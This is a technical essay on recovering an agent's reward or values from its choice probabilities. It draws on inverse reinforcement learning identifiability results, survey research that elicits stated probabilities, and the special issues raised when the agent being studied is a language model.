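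### What a second environment adds

The swap also gives the observer a way to find the right reward. Two reward functions that fit the first environment differ by w(s) − γE[w(s′)] for some function w. To remain hidden in a second environment, the same difference must also take this form there, with another function w̃ and with the second environment's discount factor γ̃ and averages Ẽ. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

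w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is the same in all states. Their Theorem 2 says that the policies from such a pair either fix the reward up to an added constant or show that no reward function fits both. The policies may come from one agent observed twice, or from two agents with the same reward function.

The robot's reward follows from two equations. Let d₁ be how much more the kitchen is worth than the study under the original wiring, and d₂ the same difference after the swap. By the formula for f, red in the kitchen gives 0.9 − 0.9d₁ more reward than blue under the original wiring and −0.9 + 0.9d₂ more after the swap. The swap doesn't change the reward, so these are equal and d₁ + d₂ = 2. Comparing red in the kitchen with red in the study gives 0.9 + 0.1d₁ = −0.9 + 1.9d₂. The only solution is d₁ = d₂ = 1. Red and blue then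 give the same reward in each room, and the kitchen gives 1 more than the study, which is the original reward. For the twin, d₁ would be 0, and no value of d₂ then satisfies both equations.

Changing the discount factor can also distinguish the two robots. If the wiring is unchanged but γ falls to 0.5, the robot that likes the kitchen heads there with probability 0.62, because its reward comes one step later and is now discounted more heavily. The twin robot gets its reward at once and stays at 0.71. In their 10-state problem, Cao and colleagues started with a policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and added a second for 0.25. The optimiser then recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

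Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's action probabilities under two discount factors identify its reward only if its actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. If every action leads to the same next state, the discount factor doesn't affect the agent's choices, so observing the agent under a second one adds no information about the reward.

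Rolland and colleagues also gave a computer-checkable form of the value-distinguishing condition. For n states, they build a table with 2n columns and a row for each state-action pair, computed from the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors. The policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the table has rank 2n − 1, meaning that all but one of its columns are independent. For the two wirings, the table has four columns and rank 3, so the condition holds.

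Passing this test does not make the answer reliable in practice. Suppose the observer compares discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 under the original wiring. With the second discount factor, the robot that likes the kitchen heads there with log-odds of 0.89, and the twin robot with log-odds of 0.90. Exact probabilities distinguish the two robots, but an observer who counted choices would need about 49,000 from one room before the typical sampling error in the log-odds fell to 0.01, the size of the gap. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the two environments must differ enough for the equations to tolerate small errors. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank itself can be misleading if the transition probabilities are only estimates, because tiny errors can change it.

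What an observer can infer about the reward also depends on which environments the observer uses. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grid worlds that have the same features in different layouts. Unlimited feedback in one layout yields a reward function that works in both, while unlimited feedback in the other leaves several candidates, some of which fail in the first layout.

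### Rewards that no environment reveals

An observer cannot identify some parts of an objective, however many environments they try. Suppose the robot also earns a reward of 5 on every sunny day. It cannot affect the weather, so this reward adds the same amount to all its options. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward when part of the state changes independently of both the agents' actions and the rest of the state. They give weather, customer demand and stock market fluctuations as examples.

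A hidden reward of this kind does no harm as long as the agent cannot influence what the reward depends on. But if an investor cares about the level of the market, and their trades grow large enough to move it, they would begin to act on a preference that no earlier choice could have shown. A described scenario helps here because it can give the agent a power that no real environment offers. For example, the observer could ask what the robot would do with a button that controls the weather.

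For many purposes the observer doesn't need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward function that fits two observed agents also produces the right policy in a third environment, even if the reward remains ambiguous.

### What the reward may depend on

An observer doesn't need a second environment if they assume more about the reward. If the reward depends only on the room, red and blue must give the same reward, and the first set of probabilities already gives d₁ = 1. This assumption rules out the twin, whose reward depends on the button. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which a reward that depends only on the state can be determined from a single policy. Fu and colleagues, who trained the simulated ants with disabled legs, worked with rewards of this kind.

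A known deadline also helps identify the reward, if the reward stays the same throughout. On its last press, a robot that likes the kitchen gains nothing by ending up there and presses at random, while the twin robot still presses its preferred button with probability 0.71. Near the end of a task, the log-odds of two actions approach the difference in their immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour under a known deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the agent can reach every state in the time available and its possible routes differ enough in how long it spends in each state.

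Swapping the wiring distinguished the original kitchen reward from its twin only under the further assumption that the reward for pressing a button doesn't depend on where the button leads. Ng and colleagues allowed the reward to depend on the next state too. Suppose a third reward function gives 0.9 for every step that ends in the kitchen. Under the original wiring, it gives the same rewards as the twin. After the swap, it leads the robot to the kitchen 71 per cent of the time, as the original reward does. It is the original reward plus shaping that changes with the wiring, so no change of wiring could distinguish the two. This ambiguity is mild, because both lead to the same behaviour under any wiring as long as γ remains 0.9.

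Rewards that depend on the next state also allow a more serious ambiguity. Suppose a lever takes the robot to the kitchen half the time and to the study half the time. A reward of 2 for landing in the kitchen and 0 for landing in the study averages 1, the same as a reward of 1 for landing in either room, so both reward functions lead to the same policy. If someone repairs the lever so that it always leads to the kitchen, pulling it gives an average reward of 2 under the first function and 1 under the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that for any state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, and any average reward, some reward function fits all the old data and gives that average in the new environment. The observer therefore has to decide in advance what the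 reward may depend on, and data from the old environment cannot correct a bad decision.

### What a long record of behaviour shows

A long record of a randomising agent's choices yields the same probabilities, so nothing so far favours exact probabilities over observed choices. Skalse and colleagues state that a softmax policy determines the reward up to shaping and the kind of averaging in the lever example. Unlimited recordings of the same agent leave those two ambiguities and also leave undetermined the rewards of moves that the agent could never make from its usual starting points. With unlimited data, then, exact probabilities add information only about these unreachable situations.

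Limited data also causes sampling error, especially for rare actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyzes how fast this error shrinks when the observer estimates a whole reward function, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. No method can do much better when each action has only one possible outcome and the model is correct. The paper's error measure ignores differences between rewards that the data cannot distinguish, so the reward can remain partly unknown even when the measured error shrinks quickly.

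Without a list of features, learning can be far slower. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that action values vary smoothly with a state described by d numbers. If β measures the degree of smoothness and N is the number of recorded steps, the squared error falls roughly as

N^(−2β/(2β + d)).

With β = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data when d = 4 and 256 times as much when d = 12. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound that falls at the same rate, so a better method would not help much. Successive steps also resemble one another, so a record from an agent that takes a long time to move between different parts of its environment holds only as much information as a much shorter record of independent steps. An observer with the exact probabilities avoids all these problems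 in the states those probabilities cover.

These error rates describe how quickly an estimate approaches one particular reward function, which need not be the agent's own. Belomestny and colleagues define the target as the reward with the smallest average square, over the situations the agent visits, among all rewards that fit the policy. They call it a canonical representative and do not claim to remove the ambiguity. For the robot under the original wiring, this rule selects a function in which the reward for red is about 0.5 higher than for blue in the kitchen. The true difference is 0 for the robot, which likes the kitchen, and 0.9 for its twin, which likes buttons, so even perfect data would lead the observer to a compromise between the two.

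### Asking about finished stretches of experience

An observer who can describe scenarios can also ask about stretches of experience instead of actions. Skalse and colleagues analyse an agent that compares two stretches and prefers one with a probability given by the softmax rule. The log-odds then equal the difference between the stretches' discounted total rewards, divided by λ. No future follows either stretch, so the equation contains no unknown v.

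Suppose the observer asks the robot to compare a single press of blue in the kitchen with no press at all. The log-odds in favour of the press are 1 if the robot likes the kitchen and 0 under the twin reward. This comparison distinguishes two reward functions that no amount of behaviour under the original wiring could distinguish. Skalse and colleagues show that if the observer can compare every possible stretch in this way, including single steps and empty stretches, the answers determine the reward for every possible move, with no unknown constant.

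The size of the difference can be inferred only because the agent's comparisons are noisy. An agent that compares the same stretches without error reveals only which total is larger. The result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the difference.

### Agents that always take the best action

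If an agent never randomises, its action probabilities are all 0 or 1 and give no information beyond its choices. In a single environment, many more reward functions are consistent with those choices than the ones that differ only by shaping, and all the solutions of Ng and Russell's inequalities are among them. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that most earlier work had inferred rewards from one fixed environment.

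Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward depends only on the state and let the observer choose the environments in which the agent acts. No experiment can determine the scale of the rewards or a constant added to them, or rule out that the agent's reward is the same in every state. The remaining ambiguity comes from not having tried the right environments, and Amin and Singh show how to eliminate it using only the agent's choices.

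Their procedure first finds the best and worst states. The observer pairs up the states, lets the agent either stay in one state of the pair or switch to the other, and sees which it prefers. Every round halves the number of candidates. The observer then compares every other state with a lottery between the best and the worst. One action stays in the state for certain, and the other leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. By adjusting that probability after each choice, the observer narrows down the value at which the agent is indifferent between the two actions.

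The two agents from earlier both value A at 2 and C at 0, but the first values B at 1 and the second values it at 1.9. The first is therefore indifferent between B and a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of A and otherwise C, while the second is indifferent when the chance of A is 95 per cent. To find the second agent's indifference point, the observer first offers it B or the lottery with a 50 per cent chance of A, and it takes B. It also takes B when the chance is 75 per cent, whereas the first agent would take the lottery, so this choice distinguishes the two. Each choice halves the range in which the indifference point can lie, so after ten choices the range is 1/1024 wide.

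A single environment can contain a lottery for every state, so the searches for different states can run at the same time. With 100 states, about 7 environments would be enough to find the best state, 7 more to find the worst, and 10 more to locate the rewards of all the others to one part in a thousand. Amin and Singh show that the number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision.

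This assumes an observer who can make any action lead anywhere. Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only build walls in a maze. By lengthening the route to one reward, this observer can learn when the agent will settle for a smaller one nearby. If the agent goes to square y when y is 4 steps away and square x is 11, that limits how much more x can be worth than y. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5. Amin and Singh found it effective to choose the mazes one at a time, each to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

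Choices in varied environments therefore reveal nearly as much about the reward as exact probabilities do. Neither determines the reward's additive constant. Choices don't determine its scale either, and probabilities do so only if the observer knows λ. However, exact probabilities require fewer questions. The second agent's probabilities for A, B and C, correct to three decimal places, place B's reward about 95 per cent of the way from C's to A's. This takes one scenario instead of ten, and λ cancels out of the calculation.

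The search by halves also needs an agent that never makes mistakes. Suppose the second agent follows the softmax rule with λ = 1, and the observer offers it a choice between B and a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of A. The lottery is worth 1 and B is worth 1.9, but the agent takes the lottery 29 per cent of the time. When it does, the observer discards the half of the range that contains the right answer, and later questions cannot correct the error. To avoid this, the observer would have to ask each question many times and count the answers, which is the same as estimating the probabilities.

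## Asking people for choice probabilities instead of choices

Economists who want people's choice probabilities have to ask for them, because nobody can put a person through the same decision hundreds of times and count the results. They have done so since the 1960s, in surveys about cars, jobs, electricity and elections. Respondents forecast their own choices, and economists use these forecasts to infer what the respondents value. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), one of several recent works that favour hypothetical choices over observed ones, notes that the choices a survey can pose "are not limited by what nature offers".

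### Why a probability is worth more than a yes

Consumer surveys have often asked whether a household intends to buy a car. Kettlewell, Walker and Yoo (2024), in *Alternative Models of Preference Heterogeneity for Elicited Choice Probabilities*, credit the economist Thomas Juster with an early argument, from 1966, that the probability of buying is more informative. A yes or no shows only whether that probability is above or below some threshold. A household with a 45 per cent chance of buying may well answer no, just as a household with no chance would.

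Charles Manski worked out in 1990 how much uncertainty a yes-or-no question can leave about what people will do. Suppose people answer yes exactly when they think they are more likely than not to buy, and suppose their beliefs are correct. If 20 per cent answer yes, at least half of those will buy, and up to half of the others may, so the share of buyers could be anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent. If the survey had asked for probabilities, their average would have given the share directly.

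### Uncertainty that a real choice would remove

In 1999 Manski gave another reason, which is that survey scenarios are incomplete. A survey might describe two jobs by their pay and hours but leave out the commute, the manager and the chance of promotion. Survey designers keep descriptions short to avoid overloading people. Kettlewell and colleagues cite a review in which 74 per cent of recent choice experiments in health economics used six features or fewer. Someone with two real job offers would learn many of the missing details before choosing. A survey respondent who has to name one job must guess or ignore those details, but one who gives a probability can express uncertainty about them.

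This doubt is called resolvable uncertainty because a real choice would supply the details that settle it. Resolvable uncertainty makes probabilities informative even for people who never choose at random. Suppose Ana and Ben always take the job they like better. A survey shows them two jobs, X and Y, whose descriptions differ only in pay, and both think the unlisted features could favour either one. For each of them, the dollar value of X's unlisted features minus that of Y's follows a logistic distribution, the bell-shaped curve that describes the difference between two Gumbel draws. Its scale is 5,000 dollars for Ana and 10,000 dollars for Ben.

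| Extra pay in job X | Ana's probability of taking X | Ben's probability of taking X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dollars | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 dollars | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 dollars | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 20,000 dollars | 0.98 | 0.88 |

If they had to choose one job, both respondents would choose X whenever it paid more. Their probabilities also show how much pay it takes to outweigh the factors the survey left out.

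In the usual random utility model, the agent knows the hidden part of each action's value but the observer doesn't. Here the agent doesn't know it yet either. The softmax rule is the same, but the noise scale λ now measures how much the missing details matter, so it depends on the scenario as well as the person. If the survey added the commute and the chance of promotion, λ would usually shrink and the answers would move towards 0 or 100 per cent, even though nobody's preferences had changed. If the description were complete and Ana always took the best option, she would answer 0 or 100 per cent, which would show which job she preferred but not by how much.

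### The electricity study

Asher Blass, Saul Lach and Manski applied this idea in a 2010 study of how much electricity customers in Israel valued a reliable supply. Respondents gave the probability that they would choose one service option over another.

For a single household, two such answers could be enough to put a price on a power cut, just as two scenarios earlier gave the dollar value of an hour. But households differ, so the equations from a whole sample do not agree. Blass and colleagues wrote the log-odds of option 2 against option 1 as

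ln(P₂/P₁) = b·(x₂ − x₁) − c(p₂ − p₁) + e.

Here x lists an option's features, p is its price, b and c are the average weights people put on the features and the price, and e is the effect of a respondent's weights differing from those averages. This is a linear regression with the log-odds as its outcome. The researcher has to assume that each respondent follows the softmax rule, but doesn't need to know how tastes vary across the population, as long as they vary symmetrically around the average.

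Answers of 0 and 100 per cent are a problem because their log-odds are infinite. Some people who give these answers are probably rounding, and mean something like 1 or 98 per cent. Blass and colleagues replaced the two extremes with 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, which have log-odds of −6.9 and 6.9. These replacements are arbitrary, and they can strongly affect the result of an ordinary regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors. Suppose five people answer the same question with 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent. The average log-odds are 2.35 if the last answer is replaced with 99.9 per cent, but 2.81 if it is replaced with 99.99 per cent.

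Blass and colleagues therefore used least absolute deviations, which chooses the weights that minimise the sum of the absolute errors rather than the squared errors. This fits the median answer instead of the mean. The median of the five log-odds is 1.39, the value for 80 per cent, whichever replacement the researcher picks. But if three of the five had answered 100 per cent, the median would be that arbitrary replacement.

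The estimator also works poorly when people differ, as Ana and Ben do, in how much the missing details matter to them. Each person's λ divides all of that person's weights, and Kettlewell and colleagues show that a standard regression can't separate this common factor from the average weights. Dividing one average weight by another gives the willingness to pay of an imaginary average person, which can be far from typical. In their data on cars, a model that lets tastes vary estimates that the average person would pay 1,954 Australian dollars for a 10-point rise in the share of stations offering the car's fuel, while the median person would pay 938.

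Other economists have applied the estimator widely. Pedersen and colleagues used it in 2020 to study medical students' demand for jobs in general practice. For *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities in Hypothetical Elections to Study Decisions to Vote* (2013), Delavande and Manski asked people how likely they would be to vote in hypothetical elections.

### One survey, two question formats

If probabilities and choices express the same preferences, both should lead to the same weights. Kettlewell and colleagues tested this in a 2017 online survey that showed each Australian respondent eight pairs of cars. The cars differed in price, size, fuel, running cost, emissions, recharging time, driving range and the number of stations that could refuel them. The survey randomly assigned each person either to name the car they would choose or to give probabilities. The final sample included 525 people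 who named a car and 202 who gave probabilities.

About 80 per cent of the stated probabilities lay strictly between 0 and 100, so asking only for a choice would usually have missed some doubt. Kettlewell and colleagues fitted the same model of preferences to both groups, adding an allowance for misreporting in the probability group. The table gives the average person's willingness to pay when tastes are allowed to vary from person to person, with standard errors in brackets.

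| Change in the car | From probabilities (AUD) | From choices (AUD) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cost 1 dollar lower per 100 km | 1,860 (450) | 1,680 (170) |
| 100 km more range | 2,190 (820) | 2,680 (350) |
| Recharging 1 hour faster | 2,290 (1,180) | 2,810 (510) |
| Available at 10 points more of all stations | 1,954 (478) | 1,949 (269) |
| Medium instead of small | 4,000 (4,250) | 7,840 (1,790) |
| Battery electric instead of conventional | −4,220 (7,110) | −7,780 (3,100) |

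The two formats give similar estimates for the numerical features. The estimates for size and battery power differ more, but by less than the sampling error in the difference, even though only the choices give a statistically clear result for these features. Kettlewell and colleagues suggest that people are unsure what size of car they will need and what will happen to the electric car market, and that stating a probability lets them express this uncertainty.

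In this model, the probabilities gave less precise estimates than the choices did. Their standard errors are roughly twice as large, and the smaller size of the group that stated probabilities explains only a factor of 1.6. People round their answers, often to multiples of 5, and a carelessly stated probability may carry little more information than a choice. Probabilities seem to do better in the most flexible model, which also lets λ vary between people. Most of their standard errors there are smaller than expected for a group of that size. But Kettlewell and colleagues had to use a cruder numerical approximation to fit that model to the choices, and did not need one for the probabilities.

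The estimates differed most clearly for cars that run on liquefied petroleum gas. In a model where λ varies, the probabilities imply that the average person values such a car at about 19,300 dollars less than a conventional one, while the choices imply 4,500 dollars less. Both estimates are statistically significant. Australians turned away from these cars in the following years, which fits the direction of both estimates but doesn't show which is more accurate.

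The results became unstable when Kettlewell and colleagues replaced the softmax rule with an estimator that assumes only that people give the better car a probability above one half. With this weaker assumption, the probabilities implied that the average person would pay 22,500 dollars extra for a hybrid, while the choices implied that they would want a discount of 36,600 dollars. The two estimates also had opposite signs for every other type of fuel. Eight questions per person were enough to estimate how much people care about running costs, but an analyst can learn little from the data about fuel preferences without assuming a particular link between values and probabilities.

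### Forecasts and later decisions

Agreement between two kinds of hypothetical answer doesn't show that either predicts real behaviour. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) compared stated probabilities with what the same people later did. In 2016, a large American survey of older people asked some respondents to estimate their chance of working for pay in two years, once assuming good health and once assuming poor health. The 2018 round recorded their actual health and work. The analysis covered people aged 50 to 65 who were working or looking for work in 2016.

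| | Out of work, good health | Out of work, poor health | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in 2016 | 14.3% | 38.5% | 24.2 points |
| Estimated from actual outcomes in 2018 | 15.2% | 31.0% | 15.8 points |

On average, the forecasts were almost exactly right for good health, which most respondents already had. For poor health, respondents overestimated their chance of being out of work. The error was mostly among people aged 60 to 65, who put that chance at 54 per cent when the actual outcomes imply 36. If we treat the whole group as one agent for a rough calculation, the forecasts imply that poor health reduces the log-odds of working by 1.32, compared with 0.92 from the outcomes. An observer relying on the forecasts would therefore overstate the effect of health on the value of working by more than 40 per cent.

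Comparing the outcomes of healthy and unhealthy people can also mislead. People who were in poor health in 2018 had been twice as likely to be out of work in 2016, so they may have been less attached to work whatever their health. To correct for this, Méango and colleagues compared healthy and unhealthy people who had given similar pairs of probabilities, then averaged the differences over the whole group. This method works even if the answers are biased, as long as the traits that make some people keep working also shape their answers. The corrected effect was 13.8 points, with a standard error of 4.2, close to the uncorrected figure. The estimate still depends on people reporting their health accurately, and someone who has lost a job might report poor health partly for that reason.

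A person's forecasts can indicate what kind of person they are, even when they shouldn't be taken literally. Before they fell ill, people who later became sick gave probabilities of working that were 5 to 7 percentage points lower than other people's in every health scenario.

The earlier paper *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (Méango, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why people's forecasts of their decisions can differ from the decisions they make. People may be wrong about the circumstances they will face, such as how tiring their job will be when they are ill, or about how they will weigh those circumstances, for example because they underestimate how much immediate rewards will influence them. Both errors can produce the same gap between forecast and behaviour, so researchers cannot tell them apart using data on forecasts and yes-or-no decisions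 without further assumptions.

### Testing the assumed distribution

The softmax rule follows from resolvable uncertainty only if the missing details have a Gumbel (type I extreme value) distribution. Almost every study of stated probabilities assumes this, but an analyst can avoid the assumption by varying a payment. Suppose a student gives a 50 per cent chance of taking a private-sector job when the public-sector alternative pays 2,000 dollars more. Then, in the student's view, the private job's other advantages have a 50 per cent chance of being worth more than 2,000 dollars. If the stated chance falls to 25 per cent when the public job pays 5,000 dollars more, those advantages have a 25 per cent chance of being worth more than 5,000 dollars. Each answer gives one point on the distribution of the advantages' value, whatever its shape.

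Méango and Girsberger (2025) prove in *Just Ask Them Twice* that an analyst can recover how these points vary across a population from one question per person, if the survey assigns the pay at random. With two questions per person, the analyst can also recover how much people would pay for a change in some other feature. Preferences between the sectors varied widely among the students they surveyed at two selective universities in Côte d'Ivoire. At equal pay, a tenth of the students valued a private job over a public one by at least 60 per cent of the average public wage, while another tenth valued a public job over a private one by at least 69 per cent of that wage.

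Méango's *Is the Distribution of Resolvable Uncertainty Type I Extreme Value?* (2025) uses the same idea to test the usual assumption. Under the softmax rule, raising a person's answer from 50 to 75 per cent takes a change of ln 3, or 1.10, in the log-odds. Raising it from 50 to 90 per cent takes ln 9, which is twice as much. So if utility is linear in pay, the second rise must cost twice as much money as the first for everyone, however much the missing details matter to them. Méango divided these costs by the number that the softmax rule predicts, then compared their distributions within each sample. If the rule is right, the distributions should coincide.

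| Survey | Test statistic | Rejects at the 1% level above |
|---|---|---|
| New York University students, choosing jobs | 51.1 | 36.9 |
| Students in Côte d'Ivoire, choosing public or private jobs | 223.2 | 38.7 |
| US residents, deciding whether to move | 55.9 | 36.9 |
| Arizona State University students, deciding whether to enrol | 68.2 | 38.3 |

In all four surveys, the test rejected the combined assumption of a Gumbel distribution and linear utility, so either could be wrong. An observer who turns log-odds into differences in value needs both to hold.

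Méango also tested the weaker assumption that the missing details are equally likely to favour either option by any given amount. Of the four surveys, only the New York one was consistent with this. That makes sense, because the New York students chose between unlabelled jobs, while labels such as "public sector" or "staying at home" bring their own associations. The amount of uncertainty also differed greatly between surveys. Nearly three quarters of the US residents were certain whether they would move, so their answers showed which option they preferred but not by how much.

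Assuming the wrong distribution can change the conclusions. Méango estimated how much of their earnings women in the New York sample would give up to avoid an extra hour of work a week. Without the softmax rule, most of the estimates were between 0 and 2 per cent. With it, the estimates varied much more, and some women appeared to want longer hours.

### When the respondent is a language model

A person can report how likely they would be to work if they were in poor health, but they will live through the next two years only once, perhaps in good health. Researchers can therefore check such forecasts only by averaging over many people. With a language model, they can run each scenario hundreds of times and compare each forecast with how often the model makes that choice.

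A model doesn't get tired of questions either. The surveys that estimate each person's own weights have asked up to 16, 22 or 42 questions per person, and Méango and Girsberger worry that people stop paying attention. A researcher could give a model thousands of scenarios, vary a payment in small steps, and trace how its probabilities change without assuming the softmax rule.

But repetition doesn't remove a bias that is the same on every run. In a survey, one person's exaggeration may offset another's understatement, and least absolute deviations relies on something like this in its assumption that individual differences are symmetric. Copies of one model share their biases, so those biases don't cancel across a thousand answers as they might across a thousand people.

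People and models may also infer missing details from the ones they are given, which Méango calls the fill-in problem. Someone who reads that a job is very well paid may assume that the hours are long, and the weight on pay then reflects both their preference for pay and their belief about the hours. Survey designers try to prevent this by telling respondents that the options are alike in every other way.

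Resolvable uncertainty applies only partly to AI models. Suppose the model that handles refund requests approves 95 per cent of late requests for unopened goods and 40 per cent of those for opened goods. If half of real late requests are of each kind, a forecast for "a late request" that allowed for the missing detail would be 67.5 per cent. Running the model on those three words could give an approval rate of 80 per cent, for instance because it often reasons as if the goods were unopened. The 80 per cent describes how the model responds to an incomplete request, while the forecast describes how it would respond to complete ones. To check the forecast, the researcher has to write out both versions of the request and run the model on each.

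Writing out both versions also has an advantage that a survey of people lacks. Ana's answers would all be 0 or 100 per cent once she knew everything about the two jobs. The refund model's decisions still vary from run to run when the request is complete, so the researcher can fill in the missing details and still get informative probabilities. However, those probabilities no longer come from resolvable uncertainty, and the researcher needs to explain the model's remaining randomness before inferring values from it.

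## Why the same probabilities can fit different objectives

The softmax rule is one possible assumption about why the refund model's decisions vary from run to run. Other assumptions fit the same probabilities just as well but imply different values for the options, and some rank the options in the reverse order.

### What can make an action uncertain

Suppose an agent takes option A in 60 per cent of runs and option B in the rest. It may misjudge the options by a random amount each time, which is the kind of error the softmax rule describes. It may sometimes pick an option without regard to value. Or it may be indifferent between the two and choose based on something irrelevant, such as their order.

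It may also mix on purpose, or notice one option more easily than the other. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Linear Discrete Choice*, combine these two possibilities. In their model, each option has a utility u and a salience m, which measures how readily it attracts attention. The agent chooses its own probabilities. It wants a high expected utility, but giving an option probability P costs it P²/2m, so it spreads its choices and leans towards salient options. For a choice between A and B, the best mixture is

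P(A) = [m(A) + m(A)m(B)(u(A) − u(B))] / [m(A) + m(B)],

provided the result lies between 0 and 1. If both options have a salience of 1, a probability of 0.6 means that A is worth 0.2 more than B. If A's salience is 3, the same probability means that A is worth 0.2 less.

| How an agent might come to take A 60 per cent of the time | Value of A minus value of B |
|---|---|
| Softmax rule, λ = 1 | 0.41 |
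| Softmax rule, λ = 10 | 4.05 |
| Takes the better option, except for random picks in 80 per cent of runs | Any positive amount |
| Is indifferent, and an irrelevant detail decides | 0 |
| Mixes on purpose, options equally salient | 0.2 |
| Mixes on purpose, A three times as salient as B | −0.2 |

A language model has one more source of randomness: the sampler, the program that draws each token from the model's probabilities. The operator sets the sampler's temperature, so the randomness it adds is not evidence of what the model values. If a single token determines the action, a researcher can undo the temperature's effect by multiplying the log-odds by the temperature. If the model reasons before acting, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and there is no simple correction.

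### The noise scale and the size of the values

Under the softmax rule, the probabilities depend only on each value divided by λ. Multiplying all the values and λ by ten leaves every probability unchanged. An agent that takes the safer of two options 90 per cent of the time may care more about safety than one that does so 70 per cent of the time, or it may just choose more consistently.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) faced this problem in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* when they estimated the weights language models give to money, equality and the environment. Choices could not reveal the common scale of these weights, so they required the sizes of the weights to add up to 1. Choices can still reveal exchange rates, such as how much money a unit of environmental benefit is worth to the model.

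An unknown λ therefore matters little if it stays the same, but if it changes between scenarios, the inferred exchange rates are wrong too. The agent in the first example gives an hour a weight of 0.4 and a dollar a weight of 0.03. If it finds the second scenario harder to assess, so that λ is 2 there instead of 1, the log-odds in that scenario fall from 0.5 to 0.25. An observer who assumes that λ is always 1 then calculates a weight of 0.32 for an hour and 0.038 for a dollar, and concludes that the agent values an hour at about 8 dollars instead of 13.

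Two equations in two unknowns usually have a solution, so the observer gets no warning that one scenario had a different noise scale. A third scenario would probably contradict the other two, but it wouldn't show which of the three had the unusual noise scale. If every scenario could have its own λ, a choice between two options would reveal only which one was better. Scenarios with three options are more informative, because each gives two independent log-odds with the same λ, and their ratio doesn't depend on λ.

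Economists have reached opposite conclusions from the same data for this reason. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites an analysis by Buschena and Zilberman of decisions under risk. When the analysis assumed that all choices were equally noisy, the data favoured theories in which people depart from expected utility, the standard rule of judging a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes. When it allowed the noise to vary between choices, no other theory improved on expected utility.

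### When an agent usually takes the option it values less

The assumption about noise can even determine which option an observer thinks the agent values more. Suppose A is worth 0.2 less than B to an agent, but the agent misjudges the difference each time. With probability 0.6 the error is 0.5 in A's favour, and with probability 0.4 it is 0.75 in B's favour. The errors average zero, because 0.6 × 0.5 equals 0.4 × 0.75. A seems better by 0.3 in the first case, and B seems better by 0.95 in the second. The agent therefore takes A 60 per cent of the time, although B is worth more to it. An observer who applied the softmax rule with λ = 1 would conclude that A is worth 0.41 more than B.

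Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that an observer cannot infer from choice probabilities which of two options an agent prefers without assuming something about the distribution of the errors. If the errors are symmetric, meaning that an error of any given size is equally likely to favour either option, then the option the agent usually takes is the one it values more. However, only one of the four surveys that Méango tested was consistent with symmetry.

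Asymmetry can also arise without any mistakes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between 1 dollar for certain and a lottery ticket with a 1 in 20 chance of 20 dollars. The person's utility from x dollars is x^α, where α measures their appetite for risk and varies from day to day, with every value between 0.4 and 1.4 equally likely. They take the ticket only when α is above 1, which is 40 per cent of the time. The dollar always has a utility of 1. The ticket's expected utility is up to 2.31 higher on the days they take it and at most 0.83 lower on the other days. Averaged over all days, it is about 0.05 higher, even though the person usually chooses the dollar.

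It is debatable whether this person really prefers the ticket. The proof defines a preference by the average difference in utility. If it used the median difference instead, people would by definition prefer whatever they choose most often, and the problem would disappear. The average is a natural definition for an agent that has fixed values but makes errors about them, provided the errors have no overall bias. If an agent's tastes change, there may be no single correct summary, and an observer has to choose one.

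### What response times add

People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to learn about the errors. They assume that the larger the difference a person perceives at the moment of a decision, the less time the decision takes. In the example with the two errors, B seems better by 0.95 when the agent chooses B, and A seems better by only 0.3 when it chooses A, so the agent would choose B quickly and A slowly.

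By their main theorem, the person values A at least as much as B if, for every time limit, A is chosen at least as often as B among the decisions made within that limit. The observer can apply this test without knowing exactly how decision time depends on the perceived difference. In the example, A fails the test because the fastest decisions all favour B, and B fails because A leads once the slow decisions are included. The observer therefore reaches no conclusion rather than a wrong one. If the errors are in fact symmetric, the test always identifies the preferred option.

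With symmetric errors, response times can also predict choices that nobody has observed. If someone is slow to choose C over A but quick to choose C over B, C must be only slightly better than A but much better than B, so the person prefers A to B. All this assumes that people choose faster when the options differ more in value, which may not hold when someone feels a sudden impulse towards one option.

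A language model has no obvious equivalent. It does about the same amount of computation for each token however close the options are in value, so the time it takes to give a one-token answer reveals little about its values. The length of its reasoning varies more, but also depends on instructions and settings. Abels and colleagues, for example, set all their models to low reasoning effort for questions about preferences. Before using reasoning length as evidence, a researcher would have to show, on tasks where the values are known, that the model reasons longer when the options are closer.

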